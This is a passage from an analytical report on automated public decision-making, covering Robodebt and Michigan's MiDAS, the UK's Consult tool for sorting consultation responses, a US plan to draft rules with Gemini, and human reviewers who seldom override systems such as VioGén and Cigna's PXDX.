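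A hypothetical benefit pays A$500 a fortnight. Recipients can earn A$150 a fortnight before the benefit is reduced, and they lose 50 cents of it for every dollar they earn above that. A student works for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, earning A$1,500 a fortnight, and claims nothing. For the other 13 she studies, earns nothing, reports this truthfully and receives the full A$500 a fortnight. She has been paid correctly, so she owes nothing.

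Her annual income is A$19,500, an average of A$750 over 26 fortnights. When the department applies this average to the half-year when she was studying, she appears to have earned A$600 a fortnight above the limit, which would have reduced her benefit by A$300 a fortnight. The department therefore calculates a debt of A$3,900 over those 13 fortnights.

Averaging is accurate for somebody who earns A$750 every fortnight but inaccurate when earnings vary, as they often do for people who move on and off benefits. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* notes that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Peter Whiteford of the Australian National University, who wrote that article, had criticised averaging in 2017. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* quotes him recalling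 that he thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

Before the scheme, compliance officers treated a mismatch with tax records as a reason to investigate. They picked the cases most likely to involve a real overpayment, about 20,000 a year, and asked recipients or employers for payslips showing when the person had earned the money. An officer who checked the student's payslips would have seen that her wages stopped before her benefits began.

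Officers still handled cases in the 2015 pilot, although they too could fall back on averages. The 2016 online system removed them from most ordinary cases. It notified recipients of the mismatch and asked them to confirm or correct the income figures. If they did not reply, or could not find old payslips, the system used the average. In practice, recipients now had to show that they did not owe the debt, although the burden of proof should have been on the department. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some had to do this for jobs they had left years before.

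In its 2015 budget, the government forecast that the scheme would save well over A$1 billion. Part of that saving depended on the lack of a manual check, because an officer who saw the student's payslips would have recovered nothing from her.

### Why legal warnings failed

Lawyers at Australia's Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advised in late 2014 that averaging in this way did not comply with the law. An early version of the proposal said the government might have to change the law. The version that went to cabinet said no change was necessary, and ministers approved it. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that the practice was unlawful, but the department left that advice in draft and carried on. Officials could ignore the lawyers, who had no power to stop the scheme, and following their advice would have meant giving up savings already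 in the budget.

Michigan's agency had similar trouble. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led its policy unit, testified that he had recommended against using the logic trees to find fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan said in its 2021 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* that it was unclear which director had received the advice. Geskey had not reviewed whether averaging wages was legal.

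### What the Royal Commission found

In August 2022, Australia's government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. The commission heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), and delivered its report in July 2023. The report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as the government quoted in Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It also found that the department's use of averaging gave inaccurate results and did not follow the rules for calculating income, according to the library record of the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

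From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, an average of at most about A$4,300 each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

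In 2020, the government settled a first class action by agreeing to refund or cancel the debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. It later agreed to pay a further A$475 million. A court approved that settlement in June 2026, by which time the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people were to receive payments. In September, Parliament passed a bill that, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), exempts the payments from certain tests that could have reduced what recipients kept.

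Michigan paid much less. It began refunding $20.8 million after its review, and in October 2022 the State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million class settlement. The settlement excluded anyone whose money the state had first taken before 9 March 2015, because the courts had ruled that their claims came too late.

### Were there too many cases to check?

The obvious defence of both schemes is that staff could not have checked so many cases by hand. Michigan's agency did have a heavy workload. In September 2014 the contractor managing the MiDAS project reported that old cases made up 33% of the agency's work and that it expected the backlog to continue, according to Government Technology.

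But the number of fraud findings was manageable. The computer settled 40,195 of them alone, about 1,830 a month. If each had taken an investigator two hours, which is a guess, and each investigator had 140 hours a month for cases, the agency would have needed about 26 full-time investigators. The 2012 layoffs saved about $35 million a year, or $81,000 a person, so 26 people would have cost roughly $2 million a year. Training them would have taken time, and difficult cases would have taken more than two hours, but even at three times the cost, the investigators would have been cheaper than the refunds.

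The agency later showed that its staff could keep up with the cases. In the first four months of 2017, they reviewed 14,454 old cases, about 3,600 a month. This was nearly twice the rate at which MiDAS had issued findings without staff involvement, although rechecking a case may take less time than investigating it for the first time.

Automation also moved some of the work to judges and claimants, whose hours would not have been counted as part of making the original decision. The backlog of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. An advocate for claimants told FOX 17 that people took time off work and travelled to hearings where the judge then dismissed the case.

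In Australia, the defence holds for the number of cases the department chose to pursue. The department had been examining about 20,000 cases a year, and Robodebt at its peak started about that many every week, more than a team of the old size could have handled. But the department could take on that many only because it had dropped the check, so the volume cannot be the reason for dropping it. It could have kept investigating only the most suspicious mismatches.

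The department could probably have afforded to check the others as well. If an officer had spent five hours on each of 400,000 people, at A$60 an hour, the work would have taken about 275 full-time officers for the life of the scheme and cost A$120 million, a small fraction of what the government eventually paid. Those figures are assumptions too. The department lacked staff for the work, but a bigger financial problem was that the checks would have shown that many people owed nothing, which would have destroyed much of the forecast saving.

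Michigan's agency may also have been slower to look for mistakes because it earned money from them. The fund that received penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. This does not show that anyone designed MiDAS to accuse innocent people.

### Who brought people back

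The director of Michigan's agency, Sharon Moffett-Massey, ordered staff to switch off the automatic fraud findings around August 2015, after employees warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. The agency was also under some outside pressure, because judges were already rejecting most of the findings that reached them and FOX 17 was asking questions. But it acted before Bauserman sued in September and before the US Department of Labor formally found in November that the practice broke federal rules.

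When a federal official wrote to Moffett-Massey in September that an automated system could not decide fraud, she replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. The agency seems to have restored human investigators because the results were bad, rather than because of the legal objection. It could do so fairly quickly because it still employed people who noticed the problem and could reach the director. This supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument that employees restrain an institution from inside. An agency without such employees might have taken longer.

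Legislators and courts then made the change harder to undo. In December 2016 the legislature passed a bill that wrote the reforms into law. A settlement in a federal lawsuit also committed the agency to them, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The Michigan Supreme Court decided in 2022 that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. But in 2023 the Sixth Circuit gave two managers, Moffett-Massey and Geskey, immunity, partly because the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a right to appeal before the state took any money. The court did not decide whether the notices were good enough.

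Neither internal warnings nor the press stopped Robodebt in Australia. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it for almost three more years, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's banking regulator. A tribunal repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging. The department accepted each decision without appealing, so no higher court ruled on the method and other recipients kept receiving demands. Official watchdogs also looked into the scheme without stopping it, and the Royal Commission criticised the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) on the legal blog barnoldlaw.

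The scheme ended only after recipients took the government to the Federal Court. One of them, Deanna Amato, challenged a debt of about A$2,900 with help from a legal aid office. The government's most senior lawyer advised it that debts based only on averages were unlawful, and in November 2019 it stopped raising them. It conceded Amato's case later that month. Australia's agency took more than four years to stop relying on averages alone, compared with the 22 months Michigan's agency took to put people back in charge of its accusations.

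## Governments that use AI to read public submissions and draft rules

The British government now uses AI to process messages from citizens, whereas the software in Michigan and Australia sent accusations to them. Before changing a policy, the government often holds a public consultation, in which anyone can answer a set of questions. It runs about 500 of these a year. Until recently, officials or hired contractors read and sorted the answers. A government tool called Consult now does some of this work. Because Consult uses a large language model, it is evidence about how institutions use modern AI, unlike MiDAS and Robodebt.

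### From answers to a ranked list

Consult had its first live test in early 2025, when the Scottish Government asked how it should regulate procedures such as lip fillers and laser hair removal. According to the government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*, 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations replied.

DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, described how the tool works in a public record in May 2025. A language model, at that time OpenAI's GPT-4o, first marks each answer as for or against the proposal. It then lists the themes in each batch of answers, merges the lists and rewords the themes to sound neutral. Officials edit and approve the resulting list. The model then assigns each answer any themes that fit, and a dashboard shows how often each theme came up.

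Scottish officials took part at two points. Four revised the themes, for example by splitting one about all legally protected characteristics into a separate theme for each. Six then went through the answers one at a time and corrected any themes they thought the AI tool, Consult, had assigned wrongly. This is an AI draft with human sign-off. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that agreeing on the themes was exhausting but checking the assigned themes was quick, with a median of 23 seconds per answer. The evaluators belong to the Incubator for AI, the government unit that built Consult.

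### Does it agree with people?

The reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of answers. The evaluators also calculated an F1 score, which gives credit for partial matches. It combines precision (P), the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted, and recall (R), the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R). If Consult assigns only "training" and the reviewer decides the answer is about training and cost, P is 1, R is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. The Scottish average was 0.76.

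Makinson and colleagues argue that policymakers care more about the ranking of themes than about exact counts, and that the reviewers' changes had a negligible effect on the ranking. On one question, though, Consult ranked one theme first with 318 answers and another second with 277, while the reviewers assigned 250 answers to the first theme and 329 to the second, reversing their order. On two of the six questions, one theme moved five places.

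People also disagree about what an answer means, so the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) compared human reviewers with each other as well as with the AI tool, Consult. On a Department for Work and Pensions consultation about disability benefits, the F1 score was 0.816 between Consult and a reviewer, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers.

This result is less impressive than it sounds because all the reviewers started from Consult's suggestions. Suppose two officials edit the same draft and each changes a different 20% of it. Each agrees with the draft on 80% but with the other official on only 60%, so the draft appears more reliable than either of them. The two scores also come from different phases of the test, and experts gave feedback on the themes in between.

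An earlier test described by DSIT avoided this problem. Two policy advisers sorted the answers themselves, and a senior colleague decided which themes were correct. Consult agreed with the senior colleague on 62% of the themes, while the two advisers agreed on 70% to 73%. But Consult took three minutes instead of six hours, and the advisers made procedural mistakes, such as skipping part of an answer, in almost 2.5% of cases. OpenAI's newer models are much better than GPT-4o and could probably close the gap.

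### How many responses officials still read

The government hopes Consult will save up to 75,000 days of officials' work a year, worth £20 million. That is the work of about 340 officials if each works 220 days a year, or 150 days and £40,000 per consultation. But the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* gives £20 million as the estimated cost of the whole process, so Consult could save all of it only if nobody checked its output.

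Officials in Scotland checked every answer because this was the first live test. They told the evaluators they would rather not check everything in future, but needed more confidence in the tool first. In May 2025, the UK government announced in *Government-built "Humphrey" AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* that major consultations would "soon" use Consult without officials reviewing every response.

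An official review of the water industry in England and Wales received more than 50,000 responses. The UK government's press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results, which is less than 1.6 seconds per response. At the Scottish pace of 23 seconds per answer, the experts would have got through about 3,400 answers in that time. The press release also reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because Consult had two chances to find a match and each group had only one.

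More than 96% of the responses came through four campaigns, and the 970 from one of them followed a single template, so reading each copy would have added little. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the review, also had policy experts individually read the long submissions that water companies, regulators and environmental groups sent outside the questionnaire, because those documents did not fit its format. This meant that a customer who filled in the form might not get a human reader, even though a water company that sent a long document did.

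The number of live consultations using Consult reached 38 in 2026, across ten departments, according to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*. The Incubator for AI was not accepting new consultations in September, and it plans a wider rollout in 2027. The government does not say what share of responses officials still read. The minister Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, told Parliament that it also has no single system for counting its AI tools. Consult's numbers understate the use of AI to read responses, because the Department for Transport, which runs about 55 consultations a year, has rolled out its own tool, built on Google's AI (Horton (2026), in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload*).

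Other governments still have people read the submissions. When Australia consulted the public about regulating AI in high-risk settings, officials used AI summaries but also read every response, according to the OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026).

### What a human reader might notice

Suppose the city with the café permits consults the public on its two-metre rule. Nine hundred people ask for more outdoor tables, and one cyclist writes that the city's street maps leave out every bicycle rack installed since last spring. Consult files the cyclist's answer under "street clutter", which rises from 41 mentions to 42. The missing racks explain why the city keeps issuing bad permits. Because a consultation is not a vote, this one fact can matter more than the 900 requests, but a ranking by frequency hides it.

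Consult was poor at noticing answers that did not fit its themes. In Scotland, it used the label "Other" 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times. The tool had no such option in the disability benefits test, where reviewers marked "None of the above" for 4.5% of the 70,738 answers they checked in the main phase, or about 3,200. The evaluators' ranking comparison excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers, so it could not show whether Consult handled rare concerns well.

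The officials may have contributed to the problem in Scotland. They later concluded that most of their "Other" answers had fitted Consult's original, longer list of themes, and that they should have changed its suggestions less. Reading by hand has a similar weakness. Officials usually draw up the themes from a sample of responses, so a concern missing from the sample may not get a heading, whereas Consult draws them from all the responses. Scottish officials also thought the tool made it harder to project their own ideas onto the responses.

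Speed also matters, because sorting submissions by hand can take months and delay the government's reply. Some submissions may come from bots, and officials who read everything would spend time on those too. Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, reports that the health department classed 77% of almost 120,000 responses to a 2023 consultation as fraudulent and automatically generated, and excluded them.

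A department could let Consult sort every response and ask officials to read only the answers that fit no theme. At 19 seconds each, the median speed in the disability benefits test, 3,200 such answers would take about 17 hours. But this kind of review by exception works only if the tool identifies the exceptions, which Consult mostly failed to do in Scotland. Officials would also need to read a random sample to find out what it had missed.

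Whether people feel heard is harder to assess. The Scottish evaluators interviewed the officials who used Consult, but not the people who answered the consultation. Some of them may not care who reads their answers as long as the policy improves. Others may write because they want somebody in government to know what happened to them, and sorting their answers correctly does not give them that. The survey experiment by Wuttke and colleagues suggests that people can trust an efficient government more and still feel less in control. There may also be a legal problem. DSIT acknowledged concerns about whether departments using AI could still ensure that all responses were "appropriately read and considered".

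### Cheaper reading, fewer consultations

If sorting responses costs almost nothing, a government can consult the public more often. DSIT gave this as a possible benefit of Consult, but in 2026 ministers moved in the opposite direction. In March, the UK government's *Ministers rip up consultation culture* announced a higher bar for new duties to consult and said AI would help to identify "disproportionate" existing ones. Thomas-Symonds (2026), in *Government Departments*, said that language models were searching the statute book for every duty to consult. Hermer (2026), in *Government Departments*, said that the tool does not assess whether a duty is useful.

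In September, a letter to all ministers went further. It started from the position that consultation and reporting requirements should be "repealed, retained only by exception", as quoted in *Do we REALLY want a ‘Minister for Not Listening’?*, an article by Consultation Guru. The government says it wants newer forms of public participation instead. The Consultation Institute objects that the government should set these up before removing the existing safeguard.

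These plans are a reason to doubt that citizens will get more say just because AI makes their submissions cheaper to read. Repealing a duty to consult could exclude people far more completely than sorting their answers with Consult does. Ministers said they wanted to speed up decisions, so the plans are not evidence that AI made consultation unnecessary.

### The plan to draft US transport rules with Gemini

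The US Department of Transportation planned to use AI to write regulations. ProPublica revealed the plan in January 2026, drawing on department records and interviews with six employees. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini, Google's AI model, could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He entered a topic, and Gemini produced something like a notice of proposed rulemaking, which an agency publishes to explain a planned rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the rule.

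Gregory Zerzan, the department's chief lawyer, wanted rules to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review within 30 days. He thought producing a draft with Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes.

Staff objected that writing rules requires knowledge of the subject, existing regulations and case law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. One expected that employees would be left to proofread AI drafts. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules. That comparison has quickly become outdated as models have improved. The worry about proofreading is harder to answer, because the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since the start of Trump's second term, including more than 100 lawyers. ProPublica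 does not attribute these losses to AI, but they leave fewer people who could recognise a bad draft.

The department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, but had not published it when ProPublica reported the plan, so the report does not show that any AI-drafted rule has taken effect. In April 2026 the US Department of Transportation (2026) published a rule on its own rulemaking procedures, but it had proposed that rule in May 2025, before the Gemini demonstration, so its publication is not evidence that the plan went ahead.

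The UK government describes a more limited role for AI in drafting. Thomas-Symonds (2026, *Cabinet Office*) told Parliament that officials mostly use AI to check and criticise draft legislation and that a lead human drafter remains responsible for the text.

### Making agencies easier to scrutinise

AI could also help outsiders check an agency's work. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that governments need experts to handle complicated problems, but that expertise makes their decisions harder for courts, legislators and the public to follow. He calls the missing quality "scrutability", meaning that outsiders can understand the reasons for a decision and identify who is responsible for it. In his example, changing a single number, the US limit on fine particles in the air, took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. Few people could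 read all of that, but with AI, a judge or a citizen could ask which assumptions mattered most and whether the agency had ignored evidence against them.

Caputo proposes three safeguards. An agency would keep a file on each AI system it used, recording the system's purpose, versions and test results. The agency would have to go through a new legal process if changing the model amounted to changing the rule. Courts would defer to agencies that had properly audited their AI, rather than to agency expertise as such.

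Applying these safeguards to Consult would show which model sorted the answers and how well it performed. They might not help the cyclist, because an audit can report high average agreement even when the tool has misfiled an important answer. Caputo complains that courts have come to check procedure instead of substance, and an auditor's certificate could become another procedure for them to check.

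AI can also hide value judgements behind neutral wording. Suppose that 60 answers in a consultation mention disability, 50 mention age and 40 mention race, while 100 mention cost. A single theme for all protected characteristics would come first with 150 mentions, but if officials split it, as the Scottish officials did, cost would come first. Consult could sort every answer correctly in both cases, so its F1 score would not show that anyone had made a choice. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes a study in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle used AI to analyse 63 United Nations texts in four ways. They found no technical criterion for choosing between the methods and concluded that people have to decide.

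AI drafting may hide an agency's real reason for a rule. The presenter at the Department of Transportation reportedly called most of the text in the preambles of its rules "word salad", but a preamble is where an agency explains why it wants a rule. If officials choose the rule first and ask Gemini for reasons afterwards, the explanation may be clear and persuasive without being the reason they chose it. Government lawyers have also written justifications after the fact, but a lawyer who spends three weeks looking for a good reason and cannot find one may tell the officials who chose the rule.

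## Human reviewers who seldom overrule the machine

Scottish officials changed Consult's themes on 40% of the answers they checked. Reviewers in Polish job centres, Spanish police stations and the offices of an American health insurer seem to have rarely or never changed their computer systems' output. Those three systems used fixed rules or simple statistics, not modern AI.

### Polish job centres

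Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. An adviser interviewed the job seeker at a computer, the system scored each piece of information from 0 to 8, and the total decided the profile, according to GISWatch. The adviser could then accept the profile or change it. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, notes that the interview questions sounded open but had fixed answers. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers. It is unclear how long advisers had for each interview.

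Staff reportedly changed fewer than 1% of the profiles, but there are reasons to doubt that the profiles were nearly always right. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the data on job seekers were unreliable, and that the designers had misapplied a psychological model and fitted the formula to their own assumptions instead of to the results. In a government evaluation described in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed.

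Staff hardly ever overruled the system, even though many of their own offices considered it useless. Some local managers had discouraged or forbidden overrides, so a low override rate in those offices reflects obedience more than trust. The rate may also understate how often advisers influenced the result, because an adviser who understood the scoring could get the profile they wanted without an override by picking a different one of the 22 answers.

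Job seekers had little chance to correct a bad profile themselves. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that collected statistics from 100 labour offices, called for a right to appeal. The country's Human Rights Commissioner later challenged the scheme in the Constitutional Court, mainly on the formal ground that parliament should have specified in law which data the tool could use. The government then scrapped the scheme.

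### Spanish police and the risk of another attack

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a current or former partner, a police officer interviews her and records which of 35 risk indicators are present. A system called VioGén adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels, which determines the protection she receives. This ranges from mostly follow-up calls at the lowest levels to round-the-clock surveillance at the highest. The officer can raise the level but not lower it, as Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues explain.

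Officers accept the score about 95% of the time, officials told The New York Times for *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The figure may be much older, because Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) takes the same number from a 2014 study. The ministry has revised VioGén several times since 2014. The latest version, from January 2025, has no "no risk" category and asks officers for more detail, according to Spain in English (2025).

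The 95% also includes every case in which an officer thought the score was too high but could not lower it. The other 5% are cases in which officers raised the score, and these are only some of the cases in which they disagreed with it.

The time officers have for each case varies widely. Police near Seville interviewed one woman for about five hours. But about 20 new cases arrive in the province every day, and in some places one officer follows the cases of more than 100 women. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied more on the score when the pandemic increased their workload.

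According to the Interior Ministry, 8% of women at the lowest level and 14% of those at the "low" level later reported further harm. These cases are not necessarily errors, because 14% is what the score predicted if "low risk" means a chance of about one in seven. Killings are even harder to foresee. On average, partners or former partners kill about 16 women a year who had previously gone to the police, out of tens of thousands of active cases, and even a careful officer could not reliably pick them out. A better test of whether the scores deserved this acceptance would be whether the women whose scores officers raised went on to suffer more attacks than others who started at the same level. If they did, the officers had noticed something that the formula did not capture.

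Forensic doctors provide a partial comparison with the police, because since 2020 judges have been able to ask them to repeat the assessment on the same form. The doctors also interview the accused man, and they often see the woman when she is calmer. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) reports on 117 such assessments over about a year. The doctors' form gave the same level as the police form in 53 cases, a higher one in 40 and a lower one in 24. Judges mostly ask for a reassessment when a case is difficult or serious, so ordinary cases would probably change less often. Still, the doctors' assessments raised the level in 34% of cases, while police officers raise it in roughly 5%.

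The formula was the same both times, so the differences came from the answers people entered. An officer may be right to trust the formula and still accept an unreliable score, because the score rests on a hurried interview with someone who is frightened and wants to go home. Checking the score would not reveal this problem unless the officer also rechecked the facts behind it.

Adding another reviewer does not help much if that person relies on the same score. In 2016 VioGén rated Stefany González Escarraman's risk as negligible. A judge then refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. Nine judges in the Valencia region told Martínez Garay's team that they never treat the score as decisive, so this judge may not be typical.

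### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In many US states, a doctor employed by a health insurer must review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the largest insurers, built a system called PXDX that checks each claim against a list of the tests and treatments the company accepts for the patient's diagnosis. If the test or treatment is not on the list, the system prepares a denial for a doctor to sign. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 denials at a time in about ten seconds, without opening a patient's file.

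At that speed, doctors would spend 100 hours on 300,000 denials. Cigna allowed four minutes for a different kind of decision, whether to approve a treatment in advance, according to an article that PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, republished. Some of Cigna's medical directors complained that even four minutes was too short to do a good job. If each PXDX denial had taken four minutes, Cigna would have needed about 71 full-time doctors over the two months.

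The documents report the number of denials but not an override rate, and it is unclear how many claims the system approved or whether any doctor ever refused to sign. But a doctor who has not seen the file has almost no basis for disagreeing.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and never keeps anyone from getting care, because the review happens after the treatment. The company did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

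Reviewing and denying a claim in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many small claims. In 2014 it estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, less than an ordinary review could have cost, so much of the saving depended on nobody checking properly, as it had with Robodebt.

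Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% to do so. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused his claim for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Like the Michigan investigators who kept averaging wages, the second doctor was following a bad rule. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided that it had been necessary.

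### What a low override rate can mean

Two offices could each use AI to draft 10,000 benefit refusals and have reviewers reverse 100 of them, an override rate of 1%. One office could have an accurate system and careful reviewers, while the other has a poor system and reviewers who hardly read the drafts.

| Invented offices, 10,000 drafted refusals each | Accurate system, careful reviewers | Poor system, inattentive reviewers |
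|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong refusals drafted | 120 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals issued after review | 20 | 900 |
| Errors found by rechecking 500 issued refusals | 1 | 45 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | 42 | 5 |
| Successful appeals | 2 of 101 | 90 of 180 |

The table assumes that reviewers reverse only wrong refusals and catch planted errors as often as real ones. It also assumes that 10% of wrongly refused people and 1% of correctly refused people appeal, and that appeals always produce the right decision.

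Rechecking a random sample of issued decisions gives the clearest evidence, because it counts the errors that nobody caught. The person rechecking a case should not see the machine's answer first. At 20 minutes a case, rechecking 500 refusals takes about 167 hours.

Planted errors test the reviewers but do not measure the system's accuracy. They are most useful when the system is good, because it then makes so few real errors that the office might not notice if reviewers stopped reading altogether.

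Counting appeals takes no extra work, but they are the hardest to interpret because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to approve a treatment in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to a congressional letter quoted by ProPublica. About 16% of all these refusals were therefore overturned. The true share of wrong refusals could be higher if many people with good cases did not appeal, though some appeals may have succeeded only because the patient submitted new documents. These refusals were not PXDX claims, so the rate for PXDX claims could be quite different.

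### Experiments with right and wrong advice

In an experiment, the researchers know the correct answer, so they can see whether a reviewer was right to agree. Psychologists ran such experiments long before language models existed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of aviation, medicine and the military, in which Parasuraman and Manzey attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention. Language models may make this bias worse because they give fluent reasons for their answers.

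In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors gave 736 answers to medical questions, both unaided and with a language model's help. The help raised their overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but its effect on their judgement depended on whether the model cited a source that appeared to support its answer.

Without a cited source that seemed to support the model's advice, doctors resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when they had been right, as reviewers should. But when they had been wrong, they adopted correct advice only 34% of the time. When they thought a cited source supported the advice, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time but resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time.

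If the citations caused the whole change, they led doctors to fix 43 more of every 100 wrong answers that the model could have corrected, and to change 57 more of every 100 right answers to wrong ones. The citations would then improve accuracy only if cases of the first kind were at least 1.33 times as common as cases of the second. This failure differs from a Cigna doctor signing a batch of denials, because the doctors in the experiment had rated the sources and so were paying at least some attention, but what they saw made wrong answers more convincing.

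*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists did better. They diagnosed lung samples with and without AI, and the AI's answer was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. The researchers counted only 12 observations, a tenth of the AI's errors, in which a pathologist lost accuracy by adopting a wrong AI answer. That count presumably excludes pathologists who would have been wrong anyway. Across the trial, AI help improved a diagnosis more often than it made one worse. Unlike the doctors at Cigna, these specialists looked at the evidence themselves.

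*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, describes an earlier experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with deliberately and systematically biased AI recommendations. The clinicians' accuracy fell, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not eliminate the drop.

The same paper describes several randomised trials that raise the question of whether the human adds anything. In one by Goh and colleagues, doctors who could use GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, even though GPT-4 performed strongly alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

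This can happen because reviewers spoil correct answers as well as fixing wrong ones. Suppose the machine is wrong in a share e of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share c of those errors but wrongly changes a share h of the correct outputs. Review improves accuracy only if c × e is greater than h × (1 − e). If the machine is wrong in 4% of cases and the reviewer corrects 60% of its errors, review helps only if the reviewer spoils fewer than 2.5% of the correct outputs. If the machine is wrong in only 0.5% of cases, the limit falls to about 0.3%. As AI improves, reviewers have to be much more careful about when to intervene, and a low override rate becomes more appropriate. Goh's trial used GPT-4, which is now an old model, so this problem has probably become more common since then.

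### Green's case against relying on oversight

Many laws and policies require a person to oversee the machine as a safeguard against the risks of automation. Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people generally cannot notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, as these policies require. The policies can then do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a system it could not otherwise defend.

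Spanish law sets governance and audit requirements for fully automated decisions by public bodies, but Eticas points out that they do not cover VioGén, because an officer can change the score. The system therefore avoids some scrutiny because officers can intervene, even if they hardly ever do. Cigna's signatures may have had a similar effect. One former executive said the company's managers thought the system might fall into a "legal gray zone", and its lawyers approved it.

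Green also argues that oversight shifts blame from the agencies and vendors that chose the system to the employee who failed to catch its mistake. Ujué Agudo, who studies how AI influences human decisions, made a similar complaint about VioGén, telling The New York Times that people credit the system when it succeeds and blame "a human error" when it fails. Blame can also shift from people to the system. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on such tools, said that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police" of responsibility for assessing the situation. Either way, courts can still hold the state responsible. In 2020 Escarraman's family won a case against the Spanish state for failing to assess her risk adequately and protect her.

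Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm in the first place, and to produce evidence that its planned oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. He does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. His proposal puts the burden on the agency instead of the reviewer, which seems right, since a job centre adviser could not redesign the formula or hire more staff. But an agency might gather its evidence from fresh reviewers with plenty of time, then double their workload a year later.

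### Can better design make review work?

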